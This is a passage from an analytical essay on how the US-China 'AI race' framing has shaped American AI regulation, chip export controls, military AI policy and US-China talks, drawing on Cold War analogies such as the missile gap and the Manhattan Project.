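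The argument works only if a rule slows American developers noticeably, the delay makes the United States lose its lead, and losing the lead is worse than the harm the rule would prevent. People who use the argument seldom offer evidence for all three claims, but it has featured in most of the big American disputes over AI regulation since 2024, with mixed success.

### California's safety bill

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Transformer describes as the first American proposal to make AI companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have required developers to have a way to shut these models down, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them over serious harm. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that asked Californians to contact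 their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

The assembly passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. His stated reasons had nothing to do with China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not anyone was using a model for risky purposes. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. A governor has good reason to fear that such companies will move to another state, whatever China does. Prominent members of his own party, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill.

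Companies that believed in the contest with China still disagreed about the bill. Anthropic wants democracies to stay ahead, yet it told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, which also warns about China, opposed the bill. The website may have added to the pressure on Newsom, but there is little sign that it determined his decision.

### Biden's order and the Action Plan

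President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

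R1 can't have caused the repeal, because the Republican Party had already promised to repeal the order in its platform of July 2024. The party said there that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI, and did not mention China in that passage. Sacks was using R1 to justify a decision his party had made six months earlier. His claim about the order's effects is also doubtful, because OpenAI developed and released o1, the reasoning model that R1 followed, while the order was in force.

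The race had a larger role in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the White House titled "Winning the Race". The plan recommended faster approval of data centres, fewer federal rules and pressure on states not to regulate. Someone who wanted to build AI quickly might well choose those policies. But Arbel and Tokson report that the plan also called for removing references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks. Removing these references from voluntary guidance doesn't help anyone train a model faster, and it fits a domestic political dispute over what Republicans call "woke" AI much better than it fits a race.

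American officials have used the race to justify asking less of AI developers on safety while intervening more in the industry around them. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that the federal government has moved towards asserting influence over every layer of AI technology, mainly in the name of beating China, and that this brings American policy closer to the Chinese model.

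### Five attempts to override the states

With few federal rules in place, the main dispute moved to the states. Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, and in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Arbel and Tokson collected the arguments for this moratorium. The head of a trade association called it "important in the race against China", a lobbyist said separate state rules would slow America down, and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand.

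The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed. But the argument had failed to persuade people who believed in the race. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, had warned that if America fell behind China on AI, it would "fall behind everywhere", yet he voted against the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the resistance, partly to protect children and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their powers. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", but the moratorium is a clear counterexample.

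The White House and members of Congress have tried several other approaches since then.

| Proposal | What states would lose | Federal rules offered in return | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Enforcement of AI laws for ten years | None | The Senate removed it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Some broadband funding, if officials judged their AI laws onerous | A promise to propose some | States threatened to sue |
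| White House framework, March 2026 | Power to regulate AI development | Principles on children, electricity prices, free speech and other matters | No law |
| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Power to regulate AI development for three years | Safety plans, outside audits every six months and fines | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws less strict than the federal one | Incident reports, and audits of AI that helps to build AI | Still in draft |

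Supporters of pre-emption kept using the same argument. When the White House published its framework, Sacks said that 50 different sets of rules would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", as quoted in the Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). But the terms became steadily better for the states. The moratorium offered no federal safety rules in return. The June draft would have let states continue to regulate the use of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and large developers would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that Democrats still refused it. The race argument can't explain why the offer changed, because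 it stayed the same throughout, and the need for Democratic votes in the Senate explains it better.

No federal law overrides the states' AI laws as of December 2026, and one that simply removes them has become less likely since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan may advance the revised FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Her version would set a minimum that states could exceed. But Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the number usually needed to pass a bill over the other party's objections, and Trump could veto it. The states may well act first, since Democrats will hold 30 of the 50 governorships.

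### Who makes the argument, and why

*When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how companies use China as an argument in these disputes. It traces how the technology industry has used the race framing to promote policies including looser regulation, export controls and military partnerships. Transformer's companion article presents what executives said in advertisements, policy papers and hearings alongside the contracts, investments and government appointments that they or their allies obtained.

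Its best example is OpenAI's submission to the government on the Action Plan, in which OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it for every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on the material that companies use to train AI. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements in 2025 about protecting America's lead. A political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda.

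This is good evidence that companies use the argument when it suits them, but much weaker evidence that it sways officials, because tracing who said what can't show what officials would have decided without it. Tracing statements also can't show that the speakers are insincere. Aschenbrenner warned that the free world's survival depended on winning, then started a hedge fund that profits from spending on chips and power, but he would make the same investment if he believed his own forecast.

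Self-interest can also lead companies to ask for regulation. After the July attack, members of Congress proposed letting the government switch off AI that misbehaves, and 25 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against rules that would "drive innovation overseas". Hindustan Times' *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines* reports both events, but casts equal suspicion on companies that warn about their own products. It quotes John Thickstun of Cornell University, who thinks OpenAI's warnings are partly a bid for investment and a privileged regulatory status.

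The critics have funders too. Transformer, whose editor is one of the paper's four authors, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that works on catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the centre where the article's writer was a resident journalist. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and paid for research at RAND and CSET, which the article counts among the influences on Biden's China policy. The writer was therefore criticising some of her funder's other beneficiaries, which makes it less likely that the article simply follows the funder's views.

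### Does dropping the rules make both sides less safe?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri of Peking University's law school in Shenzhen asks whether a country becomes more secure by giving up safety rules for speed, leaving aside whether AI development is a race. He argues that it doesn't, because the extra speed produces no lasting lead, good rules impose little burden, and the dangers of unregulated AI outweigh whatever advantage remains. Capabilities also spread quickly, so a country that builds a dangerous system soon faces similar systems that others have. If two countries drop their safeguards to get ahead of each other, both end up facing more dangerous technology without a lasting lead.

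Abiri's evidence on leads is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This shows that Chinese models came closer, but it doesn't measure how far behind they are in time. The gap in scores can also shrink because a test has become too easy to separate the best models. His premise is sound for the pace of progress so far, but it doesn't address the concern that even a short lag could matter in an intelligence explosion.

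The evidence is stronger for some of these dangers than for others. He expects hacking and mass disinformation first, then biological weapons, and finally AI that nobody can control. The attack on Hugging Face supports his concern about hacking, and it resulted from poor containment, which regulators could inspect. His claim that deregulation would put biological weapons within everyone's reach is much weaker, because novices with AI models did not do significantly better at laboratory work in the trial discussed above. On loss of control, he has to rely on forecasts, as everyone does.

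The word "mutually" is the weakest part of the claim. China has not repealed its AI rules in response to American deregulation, though it did soften its 2023 rules on generative AI after the first draft, partly to help its industry. Some evidence also suggests that American rhetoric makes regulation harder to defend in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan. One Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. One remark can't establish that China's policy changed. So far, the evidence better fits one country loosening its rules than two countries loosening them in response to each other.

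### What safety rules cost

Abiri also claims that good regulation often speeds up innovation. Much of the research on this question concerns environmental rules, and he cites a 2017 review of it by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small and that regulation could encourage cleaner technologies. That supports the claim that rules do little harm to an industry, but it doesn't show that they make the industry faster. But a 2022 study by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Small app makers are a poor guide to companies that spend billions on data centres, but the study suggests that regulation can slow innovation.

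Neither side has produced a good measurement of how much regulation slows frontier AI development, but simple arithmetic shows how large the effect would have to be to erase an American lead. Suppose American laboratories are four months ahead and a set of rules slows their progress by 2 per cent. After two years they would have lost about two weeks of their lead. To lose all four months in that time, they would have to be about 17 per cent slower. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident seems unlikely to slow a company with thousands of staff that much, but a limit on the size of training runs easily could.

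A compulsory test before release, by contrast, delays customers' access by the length of the test, but the developer can go on training its next model. A rule that did delay development itself by a month would reduce the leader's relative advantage by about 16 per cent if capability doubled every four months, and by half if it doubled every month. People who expect an intelligence explosion are therefore right to care about small delays, but they also have the most reason to want the tests.

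Accidents also delay development. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack, and better containment might have prevented this. A fair estimate of how much a safety rule slows development would subtract the delays it prevents, but nobody knows how many that would be.

The complaint about conflicting state laws is stronger. A company that sells one model nationwide may have to follow different definitions, deadlines and reporting duties in California, Colorado, Texas and Utah. This favours large companies, which can afford more lawyers. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute says that these differences could disrupt innovation at a critical time for America's competitiveness. Andy Jung of TechFreedom adds that pre-emption gets harder as states pass more laws.

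But the patchwork of state laws would be a problem even if China had no AI industry, and a strict national law would solve it as well as a lenient one. The 2025 moratorium would have removed the state laws without replacing them with anything comparable. Its supporters either opposed those laws or were willing to lose them for the sake of uniformity. The June 2026 draft addresses the patchwork better because it would have replaced the states' rules on development with national ones.

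A uniform law could leave gaps, depending on where it draws the line between developing AI and using it. Texas, a Republican state, requires health care providers to disclose when patients are dealing with AI and bans the development of AI that encourages suicide. Under the White House framework, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", so Texas might lose the ban but keep the disclosure rule.

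### Rules that passed anyway

State politicians heard AI companies make the argument about China for years and still regulated them. In September 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier AI law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect staff who raise concerns. An Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment took effect the same month. New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers, takes effect in January 2027.

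Both states' laws did require less than the earlier bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to take steps to prevent disasters, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to disclose what they do. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of serious harm, and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version closer to California's. The race may have contributed to both changes, but so did lobbying, fear of losing companies and the threat of federal action. California's law also requires too little for us to learn much from it about how regulation affects the speed of AI development. Even if it has no effect, a law that required developers to pass a safety test might slow them considerably.

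The claim that regulation means defeat is hardest to reconcile with China's own rules. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public, and new rules on humanlike chatbots took effect in July 2026. The government's aims include censorship, so these rules are no model for a democracy. But they impose duties before release, and opponents of SB 1047 said such duties would give China the lead.

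American witnesses have used China's rules as an argument against regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, where Rijul Gupta of the company DeepMedia AI cautioned senators against adopting regulations like China's. The objection that rules would make America resemble China assumes that China has those rules, so it contradicts the objection that the same rules would let an unregulated China get ahead.

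The White House Accord, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, shows how far he was willing to go after the July attack. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it sets no limit on the speed of development. Outside auditors could still do some good, since companies that break a public promise risk embarrassment and perhaps new laws.

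### Cause or excuse?

Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article of October 2026 in a left-wing American outlet, claims that the Chinese threat is a performance that executives and officials use to justify an unpopular programme. The programme is unpopular, and the article cites a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their area. But it treats the lack of results on AI at September's summit as a sign that the threat may not be what officials say it is. Officials who sincerely believed in the race would also have been reluctant to make concessions to China, so the summit doesn't show whether their belief is sincere.

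The sequence of events is better evidence. Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order before DeepSeek's success, and Facebook was using the same argument against regulation years before anyone in government worried about AGI. Without a Chinese rival, Republicans would almost certainly still have repealed the order, and technology companies would still have fought state laws, citing jobs, start-ups and free speech as they also do now. In these cases, politicians and companies mostly used the race to justify choices they had already made.

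The race framing probably mattered more to Trump's decisions in 2026. After the July attack he had an obvious reason to support binding rules, and the public wanted more done about AI. That September he gave America's lead over China as his reason for resisting both regulation and a slowdown. A president who believes in the race could be expected to favor a voluntary accord that doesn't limit the speed of AI development, but so could a president with close ties to the industry. His inauguration fund took $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and several of his AI advisers came from technology investment. Both probably influenced him, and his public statements can't show which mattered more.

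Talk of a race has given opponents of AI regulation an argument that members of both American parties take seriously, though it has not stopped politicians from regulating AI. Supporters of a safety rule face pressure to show that it won't help China, while opponents seldom have to show how many months of delay it would cause. Some supporters now accept that a rule must meet this test. In November 2026, a cross-party group of House members formed an AI safety caucus, and Lau and colleagues report that its members want to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

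## What has the race framing done to security policy?

In disputes over domestic rules, Americans have invoked the race with China mostly to argue against regulation. In export policy, officials have cited the need to beat China both as a reason to keep AI chips from Chinese companies and as a reason to sell chips to them, depending largely on what they thought the race was for.

### Deny the chips or sell them

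If the goal is AGI, every advanced chip in China brings a rival closer to it. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies. Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department cut Chinese buyers off from the best AI chips and the machines for making them. The "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025 extended chip controls to most of the world. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, its purpose was to limit adversaries' access to chips and keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The rule also controlled exports of advanced models' weights, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

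If the goal is market share, the same sale counts as a victory, because a Chinese company that builds on Nvidia's chips is one fewer customer for Huawei. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would withdraw the diffusion rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the Commerce Department promised a simpler rule that "ensures American AI dominance" and complained that the old one would have harmed relations with other countries. On 8 December Trump went further, announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips.

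The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, sets out the detailed terms. Until then, officials presumed that they would refuse a licence for such a sale. Now they judge each application separately if the sale meets several conditions. It must not delay chip deliveries to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen remote users. The seller may ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said in its announcement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

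By 11 May 2026 the department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had requested. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that 272,000 of these were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, four companies the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. But approved chips are not necessarily sold. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of these chips in its third quarter and announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

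On 16 November the department tightened the controls again after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese firms. American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H200s. Most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes officials as writing that they wanted to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. The new rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule,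 which nobody had enforced.

Within a year, the same department approved the direct sale of almost 880,000 chips to companies with Chinese ties and began to require a licence before anyone abroad could rent those companies the use of 750. Trump has not settled the matter. *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that he approved new curbs three times while his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, stalled them. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that when asked about the split between Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Trump said that one wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable.

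Everyone in this dispute wants America to win, so whether to sell China more chips depends on how soon they could give China a decisive capability, whether Chinese buyers would come to depend on American suppliers, and how quickly Huawei could replace those suppliers. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently acted as though it were in a race.

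The early evidence on dependence favours neither side much. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that China was probably many years behind. Customers whose government wants them to become self-reliant are unlikely to stay dependent on American chips. But if Chinese chips are years behind, denying China American ones does more damage.

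Controls have made computing power scarcer in China without keeping Chinese laboratories away from the best chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented computing abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If China's capacity doubles every year, losing a quarter of it would set the country back about five months, and losing a third about seven. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which exporters may not send to China. If he is right, the new rule on remote access closes an important route to those chips, although companies could still smuggle them.

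### Speed in the armed forces

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, applied the race framing to weapons in a January 2026 directive. He told the armed forces that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He wanted them to be able to use new commercial models within 30 days of release, and considered moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Most of this concerns adoption. An army that takes three years to approve software gains little from its country's lead in frontier AI, and Ding could make the same argument about a hospital that adopts software slowly.

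Armed forces have much stronger reasons to hurry, though. American patients lose nothing when Chinese hospitals get better at diagnosis, but American ships are less safe when Chinese missiles get better at finding them. Because armed forces measure themselves against their opponents, each side's improvement creates a need for the other to improve. This is the pattern of an arms race, and it can occur without AGI or a finish line.

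Such competition also puts pressure on commanders to let machines decide. Suppose an officer needs 60 seconds to check an AI system's advice to fire at an incoming weapon, and the weapon takes 90 seconds to arrive. If the enemy builds a weapon that arrives in 45 seconds, the commander has to remove the check or accept the hit, even if both governments would prefer to keep people in charge. The enemy's commander faces the same choice once the first side builds a faster weapon in reply.

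Rendall and colleagues worry most about nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised to keep people in control of launches, but the Soviet Union built a system called "dead hand" to help it retaliate even after an attack had killed its leaders. A weak state that was losing ground might find automation attractive again. An opponent could also trick the AI, and officers short of time might trust it too much. These dangers come from speed in a crisis. Buying software faster doesn't have to increase them, because a government can still keep slow human checks on the use of force.

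### Can talk of a race start one?

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma, in which one state's defences alarm another, is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI often meets the second condition. A model that finds software flaws is equally useful for repairing a government's own networks and for breaking into a rival's, and a foreign analyst who can see only the data centre can't tell which use is intended.

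In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge distinguished the dangers of somebody winning a race, of running one, and of merely talking about one. They warned that the talk could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it makes careful discussion of safety harder and encourages governments to treat each other as threats. A government that hears its rival announce a race may begin to spend and keep secrets, which the rival then cites as proof that it was right.

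For this to happen, the other side has to change its behaviour because of the race framing. That is hard to establish, since rhetoric and policy usually come together. Liu and Widder found that Chinese state media called for self-reliance after DeepSeek's success, but the media were responding to American export controls as well as to American speeches. A survey experiment could separate the two by giving officials identical facts about a foreign AI programme, calling it a race for half of them and an economic policy for the rest, and asking what their own country should spend. However, this would only measure opinions, and budgets depend on much else.

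China's conduct so far counts against the strongest version of the claim that talk of an AI race creates one. Prominent Americans have talked about an AI race for years, yet the Chinese state still gives priority to adoption. Rendall and colleagues also see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They see the danger as lying ahead, since China may feel forced to race if the American narrative takes hold. Cold War history offers some support for the more modest claim that such talk makes a race more likely.

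### The missile gap and the German bomb

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Estimates of the Soviet missile force fell sharply once the United States had satellite photographs.

| Source of the figure | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| American intelligence forecast of February 1960, for mid-1961 | 140 to 200 |
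| American intelligence estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Usual figure today for 1961 | 4 |
| Soviet ceiling in the arms agreement of 1972 | About 1,600 |

The forecast was at least 35 times too high. By 1967 the United States had nonetheless built 1,054 intercontinental missiles and 656 submarine-launched missiles. The Soviet Union then built more of its own until it had more land-based missiles than the United States. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that America would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, and that each side's build-up had provoked the other's. His account is unusually good evidence that a mistaken belief about a race helped produce a real one, because he was describing his own decisions.

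The race framing was not the only cause of the American missile buildup. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the belief in a missile gap by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force wanted many more missiles than it got, regardless of how many the Soviet Union had. American missile programmes had also begun before the 1960 campaign, and the administration kept expanding them after its own experts concluded there was no gap.

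The American atomic bomb is a clearer example of that. Scientists who had fled Europe urged the United States to build one because they feared Germany would do so first. The fear was reasonable, since two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the German army had begun to study its uses. But Germany never attempted a bomb on an industrial scale. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress German physicists had made. The American project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, roughly a thousand times as much as Germany is thought to have spent.

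The project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because Germany no longer had a chance of building the bomb. He is usually described as the only scientist who left on grounds of conscience. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. By then the government had other reasons to want the weapon, including the war with Japan and its future relations with the Soviet Union.

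The American project was secret, so talk of a race did not make Germany race. The case therefore gives little support to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about language. But it does suggest that a programme created to beat a rival can continue after the discovery that the rival isn't competing. If American intelligence established that China had no AGI programme, the companies, investors and officials committed to AGI would still have other reasons to build it.

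Both cases involve fears that proved exaggerated, so they can't show how often such fears are wrong. American analysts also made the opposite mistake. In September 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier.

### Overtaken, attacked or out of control

Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to AGI could end in defeat for the United States, in war, or in the loss of control over AI. An advocate of racing would answer that going slowly makes defeat more likely. The risk of defeat is therefore an argument against racing only if America's effort would bring China into the race or make it try harder, which Rendall and colleagues think it could. Someone who expects China to race anyway, as Aschenbrenner does, can see the same risk as a reason to go faster.

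Rendall and colleagues' argument about war depends less on what China intends. Inspectors can count aircraft and missiles, but AI is hard to count, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is stronger and both go into a crisis expecting to win. One might already have broken into the other's command systems undetected. A state that expected to fall hopelessly behind might also attack while it still could. Rendall and colleagues doubt it would while superintelligence is only theoretical, but they think an attack would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

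On loss of control, they argue that a race would take time and money away from safety research, encourage secrecy and let the least careful developer determine the outcome. To illustrate the last point, suppose that a system is dangerous and that each developer, judging independently, has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that somebody releases it is 5 per cent with one developer and 40 per cent with ten. In practice, developers share methods and evidence, so their mistakes won't be fully independent and the risk would rise by less.

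They are also unconvinced by the plan to win first and then use the lead to work on safety. It requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then persuade or force China to accept its terms, and then care enough about safety to use the opportunity. They especially doubt the last step, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its builders intend.

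### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept most of the race's premises but still oppose racing. They agree that superintelligence could give one state dominance over the rest, and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of it to avoid falling behind. But like Katzke and Futerman, they expect an American crash programme to build superintelligence would invite attack.

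They propose to turn this danger into a system of deterrence, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs through hacking. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every state expected such sabotage, none would make such a bid. The three authors want governments to make the threat explicit and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

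The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice. A state that wanted to prevent superintelligence would instead have to strike first, at a building where nothing visible had happened, based on its own guess about what the computers inside were doing. Developers may also approach superintelligence gradually, in which case no single step would clearly justify an attack.

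Analysts at RAND and elsewhere have questioned whether the threat would be credible or effective. Rendall and colleagues, who cite a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Hacking is a more credible threat, but it might only delay a project. If one successful operation every six months set the project back two months, a year's work would take eighteen months. A rival four months behind could then catch up, but both projects could still finish.

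Sabotage could also make safety worse. Engineers who expect foreign hackers to corrupt their training runs have good reason to hide their work, and may find it harder to tell an attack from a fault in the AI itself. But governments already spy on each other's laboratories and probably won't stop. The proposal is most useful as a reminder that a country planning a race has to account for its rival's ability to interfere.

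### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump describes the contest with China as having a winner and a loser, yet he met Xi Jinping three times between May and November 2026, and they discussed AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed to the channel at their September meeting in Washington. The White House also announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls an AI dialogue.

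They met again for about an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said the technology must always remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for safety, but more established outlets do not confirm it.

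The military agreement has a precedent in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would cover much more, but Bessent's description leaves its limits unclear. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. These guns would break a rule that people must take part in every military decision, but not a rule limited to major actions. Neither rule includes a way for inspectors to check whether an officer considered the machine's advice or just pressed a button.

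The two governments did not agree on anything that would limit the speed of frontier AI development. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the APEC meeting Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. His administration had published its new chip controls three days before he met Xi, and China's foreign ministry had called them economic coercion. The meeting still took place, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that another was expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

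The race framing has therefore not prevented the two governments from talking, but it probably affects what they can agree on. Bessent defended the military agreement by saying it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still had to keep their lead. Neither side gives up much by promising to involve people in decisions if both already want to control their own weapons. But a government that believes in a decisive advantage would have to give up its chance of one to accept a limit on training runs.

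Safety research falls between the two. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The precedent is encouraging, but unlike a lock, which does not make a bomb more powerful, a method for making AI follow instructions reliably may also make it more useful to an army.

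### The case for naming a rival

Governments often neglect security until they can name an opponent. Aschenbrenner's complaint that American laboratories could not keep their secrets was more persuasive because he said who would steal them. Chinese companies rented advanced chips abroad for years before the Megaspeed scandal led Washington to restrict the practice. A government that treated these rentals as ordinary commerce might have allowed them for even longer. The CIA's mistake in 1949 shows that it can also be dangerous to assume a rival is far behind.

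Openly hostile rivals can still agree to arms control. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap and came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962. The next year he agreed with Khrushchev to set up a direct line between their capitals and to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty with it in 1987 that abolished a class of missiles. Fear of the rival gave both presidents a reason to negotiate, and their reputation for toughness helped them win support at home.

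Rivals made these agreements after both sides had come to doubt that they could win outright. Richard Nixon warned of a "security gap" during his 1968 campaign, but in his first weeks in office he said that "sufficiency" was a better aim than superiority. Three years later he signed an agreement that let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States. An American president who regards China as a dangerous but permanent competitor can adopt sufficiency as an aim for AI, which would be hard for one who expects superintelligence to bring dominance.

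## Which policies hold up if the framing behind them is wrong?

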